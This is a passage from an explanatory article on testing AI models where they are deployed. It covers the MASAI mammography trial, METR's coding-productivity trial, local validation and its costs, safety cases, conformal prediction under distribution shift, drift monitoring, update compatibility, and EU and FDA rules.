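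Reviewers can also become careless after a long run of good prescriptions. If they notice only 70% of the bad ones, 500 cases without an objection put the upper limit at about 0.9% instead of 0.6%. An organization can measure how many they catch by adding known bad prescriptions to the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a pharmacy. Checking only a sample of cases can also miss rare harms. Doctronic plans to have physicians check 10% of cases in its second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. If five of 1,000 renewals were harmful, a 10% check would have only a 41% chance of including any of them.

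### When the model is right and its users are not

Even a perfect review of a model's outputs does not show whether people do better with the model than without it. Grote and colleagues stress the difference between a prediction and a decision. A clinician usually has other evidence and may already have an opinion, so the model's accuracy is only one influence on what the clinician decides.

A randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), which underlies Raman and colleagues' analysis of benchmark assumptions, shows how large the difference can be. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they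 liked.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 95% | 34% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56% | 44% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either task. The models' own scores did not even predict which task people would do better on. The models were far better at naming conditions than at choosing care, but the people who used them were somewhat better at choosing care.

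All three models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking patients for what they leave out. A higher score on complete, doctor-written cases wouldn't show this improvement, because those cases leave the model nothing to ask about. The participants were also acting out a scenario. A person with real chest pain knows more about it than a written scenario includes, but may also be frightened, so the effect on actual patients could be larger or smaller.

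### The MASAI mammography trial

Randomized trials of AI can also have good results. In Sweden's breast-screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

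Screening with the model found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If the model finds cancers that would have caused harm, there should be fewer interval cancers.

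*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out in advance to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the model and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. There is good evidence that a program like Sweden's can save a lot of reading time without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that using the model will reduce the number missed.

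The result also shows how large a trial must be when the outcome is rare. Among more than 100,000 women, there were only about 175 interval cancers. A trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model halves a harm affecting 1 in 10,000 patients.

A hospital in another country still has to ask whether MASAI applies to it. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial took place in one country and covered one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share hardly changed for interval cancers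 (44.5% and 45.0%). Since the score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, a program that installs version 2.1 is using a somewhat different procedure from the one in the trial. The comparison suggests that the procedure has improved, and the program could check that on a local sample without another trial of 100,000 women.

### Running a trial at a hospital

Grote and colleagues note that randomized trials of machine-learning models raise problems that drug trials do not. One is that people learn from the model during the trial. A nurse who sees a triage model's suggestions for half of her patients may start to treat the other half differently, which makes the model's effect look smaller. The hospital can avoid this by randomizing wards or weeks instead of patients, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. This divides the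 effective sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and *r* measures how similar their outcomes are. With ten wards of 100 patients and an *r* of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 168 independent ones.

A trial also takes time, and the vendor may replace the model before it ends. MASAI recruited participants in 2021 and 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. An early safety analysis made the wait less of a problem. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the model and 5.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.052), but the result was enough to show that detection had not declined.

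### Coding tools and the time they save

A randomized trial can be much faster in software development, because developers finish many small tasks that can be compared. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran one for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

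The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased their working time by 19%, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve about 62% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified at the time, which made it one of the best coding models available.

The benchmark and trial results can both be correct. The benchmark requires only that a fix pass hidden tests, but the developers had to produce a change that met their project's standards, including those for documentation and style. They also knew the code well, so they had less need of the tools' help. A newcomer to the same project might have gained a lot from the same tools. The trial also gives reason for caution about staged releases that rely on users' opinions, since these users were wrong even about whether the tools saved them time.

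Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about current ones. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that ten of the original developers seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty range included zero.

METR does not trust the new figure much, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial understated the benefit. A popular tool can become hard to test, so an organization that wants a fair comparison should start one before its staff depend on the tool.

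### Repeating the local test

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test for as long as the model stays in use. They propose this because a hospital that has only results from elsewhere must still extrapolate to its own patients.

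The case for local testing is strong because it takes few local cases to estimate performance more accurately than a biased outside score does. There is less reason to drop external validation, since a hospital can't test every product on the market locally. Results from other sites help it choose which products to try and show how much performance varies.

One objection to recurring tests is the time they take. If two radiologists spend three minutes each on 250 X-rays, a test takes 25 hours, or 100 hours a year if repeated every quarter. Tests of this size can still miss real drops in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a comparison of two samples of 250 has about a 74% chance of showing a statistically significant drop. If it falls to 75%, the chance is only about 27%. A hospital that needs to detect small changes has to label more cases or combine several quarters.

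Delay can also harm patients. In MASAI, screening with the model found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a program that screens 100,000 women a year would find 140 fewer cancers at screening if it spent a year on local tests before using the model. This is a good argument against repeating a large trial in every country. But a local sample takes only weeks, and a silent trial can run while the hospital trains its staff, so the risk of delay is little reason to skip either.

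Small sites have the most trouble collecting enough cases. A clinic with ten relevant cases a month needs about two years to collect 250, and by then it may have a different version of the model. It can pool its cases with those of similar clinics that use the same version and settings, or settle for a test that detects only large failures. Suppose the vendor claims an accuracy of 94%, and the clinic decides to stop and investigate if the model makes five or more mistakes in 30 cases. If the claim holds at the clinic, there is a 3% chance of a false alarm. If the model's accuracy there is only 80%, the test has a 74% chance of revealing the problem after three months.

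## Deciding, limiting use and monitoring

A local test is worth paying for if it is likely enough to prevent an expensive mistake, either relying on a model that does badly in the new setting or refusing one that would have done well. The buyer can roughly calculate whether more testing would reduce the cost of these mistakes.

### What a local sample is worth

A firm that handles 100,000 supplier invoices a year might consider using a language model to process them. The model would save $3 of staff time per invoice, and each invoice it got wrong would cost $20 to correct. The firm would break even at 85% accuracy, because errors would then cost an average of 0.15 × $20 = $3 per invoice. At 90% accuracy it would gain $100,000 a year, and at 80% it would lose the same amount.

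The vendor's model scored well on other companies' invoices. The firm thinks there is a 60% chance that the model would be 90% accurate on the firm's own invoices and a 40% chance that it would be only 80% accurate. A test would cost $4,000 to set up, plus $10 for each past invoice that staff check. If staff checked 100 invoices, the firm would buy the model if it got at least 86 right. A model that is 90% accurate would fail this test 7% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate would pass it 8% of the time.

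| Choice | Expected loss from wrong reliance | Expected loss from wrong refusal | Price of the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model now | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Refuse it | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Test 100 invoices first | $3,200 | $4,400 | $5,000 | $12,600 |
| Test 250 invoices first | $900 | $400 | $6,500 | $7,800 |

The firm should stop at about 250 invoices, because checking another 150 would cost $1,500 and the remaining expected losses are only about $1,300.

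A sample is worth much less to a firm that has almost decided. If this firm had been 95% sure that the model was 90% accurate, only a score of 81 or lower out of 100 would have changed its decision. The sample would then have saved about $2,800 on average, less than the $5,000 it would have cost.

The table is also based on a bad model staying in use for a year. If the firm noticed the problem and stopped within three months, wrongly relying on the model would cost $25,000 instead of $100,000. The advantage of testing 250 invoices first over using the model at once would then fall from about $32,000 to about $3,000. Good monitoring can therefore replace some testing where mistakes are cheap and reversible.

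A hospital that doesn't want to put a price on a missed heart attack can use the same reasoning with a ratio of harms. If relying on a bad model is nine times as harmful as refusing a good one, the hospital should rely on a model only if it is at least 90% sure that the model is good.

### Safety cases

A hospital may have to defend its decision to a regulator or a court with evidence from several kinds of test. It can present that evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The writer starts with the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. Part of the case for the triage model might look like this.

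| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model recognizes urgent patients from our nurses' notes | A labelled sample of local notes and a silent trial |
| Nurses follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones | A comparison of nurses with and without the model |
| Staff will notice a broken data feed within an hour | A drill in which engineers break the feed on purpose |
| The department can work safely without the model | A shift with the model switched off |

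The vendor's 94% can support only the claim about recognizing urgent patients, and it adds little once the hospital has a decent sample of its own.

A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that work on the aircraft's safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A hospital could make the same mistake by assuming that a model is safe because it has many satisfied customers. Someone with no stake in the purchase should look for claims that the safety case has left out.

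Good evidence for one claim also cannot make up for a gap in another. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared more than 500 models on five properties: source accuracy, accuracy under shift, resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs, calibration and the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. The properties were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to certain datasets. The researchers also averaged the five into a single reliability score, but a buyer should look at each separately, since a model could get a decent average while rarely flagging unfamiliar inputs.

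### A stated operating range

When the evidence covers only part of the intended use, the hospital can narrow the written claim to that part. For example, it might limit an X-ray classifier to patients aged 18 to 75, two named machines and one version of the software. Staff or software must be able to check each limit at the moment of use, so "typical patients" is too vague. The evidence should also cover combinations of conditions. A model that does well on older patients and on portable machines may still fail on older patients X-rayed with portable machines, and a sample of 250 might contain only three such cases.

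Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, call the range of conditions in which a model can be trusted its *competence envelope*. They measure these conditions on four scales: data drift, data scarcity, contamination, and shortage of computing resources. A model is inside the envelope only if it predicts reliably and its explanations stay faithful to how it works.

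Shakhovska and colleagues defend the requirement about explanations with a theorem. Two models can be identical except that one gives weight to an input that is always zero in the test data, such as a sensor channel that is normally off. Both models give the same output on every test case, so they score the same on accuracy, calibration and any other measure that uses only those outputs. If the channel switches on in the target domain, the model that gives it weight can fail, while the other is unaffected. They conclude that an evaluator has to inspect how a model works to rule out this kind of failure before use.

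They constructed the example to prove that such failures are possible, and they don't claim that most models contain one. Inspection also requires access to a model's internals, which customers who use the model through a vendor's interface don't have. The theorem covers only evidence from before the shift. A silent trial that included cases with the channel on would reveal the difference from the outputs alone, so the theorem is at least as good an argument for testing in the target domain as for explanations.

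### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can easily enforce an age limit, but it is harder for it to detect that an X-ray or a nurse's note is unlike anything in the training data. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs score how unusual each new case is, for example by measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. If the score passes a threshold, which the hospital has to choose, the model *abstains*, meaning that it gives no answer, and the case goes to a person.

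Researchers usually score detectors of unfamiliar cases by how well they separate one dataset from another. A hospital needs to know what share of the model's mistakes a detector would catch, which can be much smaller than the share of unfamiliar cases it catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the model gets 20 of those and 38 of the 950 familiar cases wrong. A detector that flags 80% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones would send about 88 cases to a person, but would catch only about 18 of the 58 mistakes. It would miss the other 40, or 69%, mostly because they are on familiar cases, which it rarely flags.

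In this example, the error rate on the cases the model still answers falls from 5.8% to 4.4%, a drop of about a quarter. Shakhovska and colleagues report a similar drop, 28%, when they used their own monitor to decide when a model should abstain. If that figure refers to the cases the model still answered, and the model abstained on 20% of all cases, then it still made about 58% (0.8 × 0.72) of the mistakes it would have made without abstaining.

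A detector's miss rate depends on the model and the shift as well as the detector, so no single rate applies to detectors in general. The evidence suggests that the most harmful cases can be among those missed. In the experiment by Salaudeen and colleagues with a fifth collection of X-rays, choosing the images that looked least like the source did not find those on which better models did worse. A patient with a collapsed lung and no chest drain may have an ordinary-looking X-ray. The hospital can measure the miss rate by running the detector on its labelled sample and counting how many of the model's mistakes it fails to flag.

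Referral also requires enough radiologists to read the referred X-rays. At 100,000 X-rays a year, the detector in the example would refer about 8,800. If the radiologists can't read that many promptly, patients with unusual X-rays will wait longest, and some of them may be the sickest.

### The conformal guarantee

A model can also return a set of possible answers and refer the case to a person whenever the set contains more than one. *Conformal prediction* builds these sets so that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, however good or bad the model is. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90% and has 99 labelled cases that were not used in training.

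1. For each of the 99 cases, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cutoff.
3. For a new patient, it subtracts the probability of each possible answer from 1 and puts the answer in the set if the result is no higher than the cutoff.

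If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, the result for the new patient's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the results. That result therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The same reasoning underlies the rule for a tenth hospital doing worse than the nine already tested.

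The 90% is an average over all patients. If 30% of patients get a set with every possible answer in it, those sets are always right, and the single answers given to the other 70% need to be right only 86% of the time to bring the average to 90%. A hospital that acts on single answers and refers the other patients should measure the accuracy of the single answers separately.

A shift breaks the guarantee because the new patient is no longer equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 94% of patients under 75 and 54% of those over 75. If 10% of patients are over 75, the sets contain the correct answer for 90% of patients overall. At a hospital where half the patients are over 75, that figure falls to 74%.

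In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues published a correction for covariate shift. The evaluator weights each labelled case by dividing the share of such cases in the target by their share in the source. Here, the younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the older ones 0.5/0.1 = 5. The new cutoff is the lowest result for which the cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, including the new patient's own weight in the total. The cutoff rises, so the sets get larger and again contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average.

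The repair requires correct weights. The hospital can calculate them from its records for one variable such as age, but it has to estimate them for images, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Every kind of target case must also occur in the source, because no weight can make up for a group with no labelled cases. Large weights also reduce how much information the data provides. With 900 younger patients and 100 older ones, the weights above leave about as much information as 360 equally weighted cases. The relation between inputs and answers must also stay the same. If people start calling cats dogs, the pictures don't change, so every weight is 1 and the repair changes nothing.

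### Monitoring inputs and errors

A model that passes its local test in March can fail by November. The most direct way to notice is to keep counting its errors, but the correct answers needed to do so often arrive late. A screening program may wait two years to learn that it missed a cancer, and a lender may wait as long to learn that a borrower won't repay. Software can check immediately whether this week's inputs have drifted from last month's, which can give an earlier warning.

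The two kinds of drift don't always go together. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a celebrity diagnosed with a rare condition. More people then ask to be tested for it, and the mix of patients changes. That change alone doesn't show whether the model will handle the new patients well. Errors can also rise without any change in the inputs. If a hospital adopts a broader definition of "urgent", the nurses' notes will look the same as before, but more of the model's answers will be wrong.

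Input drift can still be informative. Shakhovska and colleagues used a monitor that needs no correct answers, and on texts about climate its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a model's error up to six years ahead. That supports using the monitor to identify which periods are likely to have higher error within a single topic, though it does not give the error rate for any period.

Anyone setting an alarm for errors has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose staff check 50 random cases every week, and the model has been 90% accurate.

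| Alarm if the week's sample contains | False alarms while accuracy stays at 90% | Average wait for an alarm after accuracy falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more errors | One every 41 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 12 or more errors | One every 6 years | 3.5 weeks |

If correct answers take eight weeks to arrive, both waits are eight weeks longer. By then, a hospital that sees a thousand patients a week would have used the weakened model on about ten thousand of them. Adding more alarms also increases the number of false ones. With 20 independent input measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, staff would get a false alarm about every five or six weeks, and they might stop paying attention.

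The hospital should decide beforehand how it will respond to an alarm. If errors rise slightly, it might check the data feed and label another 200 cases. If they rise a lot, it might restrict the model to the patients on whom it still performs well, or switch it off.

### Retesting after a change

An evaluation applies only to the version of a model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers normally update a model in separate steps, so an evaluation stays valid until the next update, when evaluators test again. A system that keeps learning from its users has no such steps. Corso and colleagues left these systems out of their assessment because someone would have to reassess them after every change or guarantee that the learning process itself is safe.

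Refusing all updates is not a solution either. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) point out that clinical models can perform much worse as their training data go stale, although updating them can introduce new risks.

One such risk is what Hatherley calls *update opacity*, where even experts can't tell why the new version of a model gives a different output from the old version for the same input. A doctor might see two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and get a different diagnosis from the model for each, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Two hospitals that update their copies on local data can also end up with models that disagree about the same patient.

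New errors after an update harm users even if the average score improves, because users have learned when to trust the old version. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which people working with a model became much less accurate after an update, then recovered as they got used to the new version. Bansal and colleagues proposed a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930, but only 860 of the cases are ones both versions get right. The compatibility score is 860/900, or 95.6%. Accuracy has risen by 3 points, but the new version is wrong on 40 cases where users had learned to trust the model.

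Hatherley also considers *update cards*, which would describe general changes in a model's performance, training data and limitations for users but would not explain a particular new answer. A vendor that updates its model every other day could also hardly keep the cards current. A common objection is that human experts change their minds too without anyone calling for special safeguards, to which Hatherley replies that experts can answer questions about why they changed. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but Chen and colleagues found that such reasons often lead people to predict the model's behavior wrongly.

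Hatherley thinks testing the updated model doesn't solve the problem, because what matters is how well the person and the model perform together. This is a good objection to testing the model alone, but a hospital could test nurses with the new version, as it did with the old one, and measure any drop in performance directly.

The hospital can keep a private set of labelled cases and run each new version of the model on them before nurses see it. This takes minutes, catches large failures and gives a compatibility score. The hospital needs to replace the cases from time to time as its patients change. It should test again when the model's instructions, its input form or the scanner changes, and when a new group of staff starts using the model. The triage model's test with experienced nurses, for instance, is weak evidence of how it will perform on a night shift staffed by temporary workers.

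The hospital can do this only if it knows something has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025), a study of how people respond to model updates, notes that thorough benchmarking can become impractical once AI systems are used in specialized work, so updates often happen silently.

### What the rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's policy on updates requires a vendor to test a model at each buyer's site. The AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence from the target domain. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for hiring or emergency triage.

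*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Each system's instructions must state its accuracy and how the developer measured it. The article sets no minimum figure and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine the difficulties of applying these terms.

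The European Commission's *Article 9* requires vendors to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. *Article 10* adds that test data must be representative enough for the intended purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which people will use the system. This requires evidence about the target domain, but the vendor defines the intended purpose, so a vendor that sells to hospitals across Europe could probably comply with data from a varied sample of them, without including the one that is deciding whether to buy. After the sale, *Article 72* requires the vendor to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

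Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply yet because technical standards fell behind schedule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older model that never had to meet these requirements. Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the monitoring it requires is meant to check compliance with the postponed rules.

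In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future updates approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. A manufacturer can then make a change that fits the plan without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

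The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans is not binding. The previous version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the goal as keeping the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations". Evidence about those populations is more useful to a hospital than a score on the developer's own patients, but it is still an average over many sites.

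Few manufacturers use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. About three-quarters of those plans described how the manufacturer would tell users about changes. Of these, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and only 30% included writing to users directly. A nurse could easily miss an update announced in a revised manual.

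The US standards agency NIST comes closest to recommending a local test. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organizations to demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to its intended use, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. NIST's 2026 report on statistical models for evaluation, by Keller and colleagues, has the narrower aim of helping evaluators estimate accuracy on questions similar to those in a benchmark. If a hospital wants a local test, notice of every update and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, it will have to negotiate for them in its contract with the vendor.
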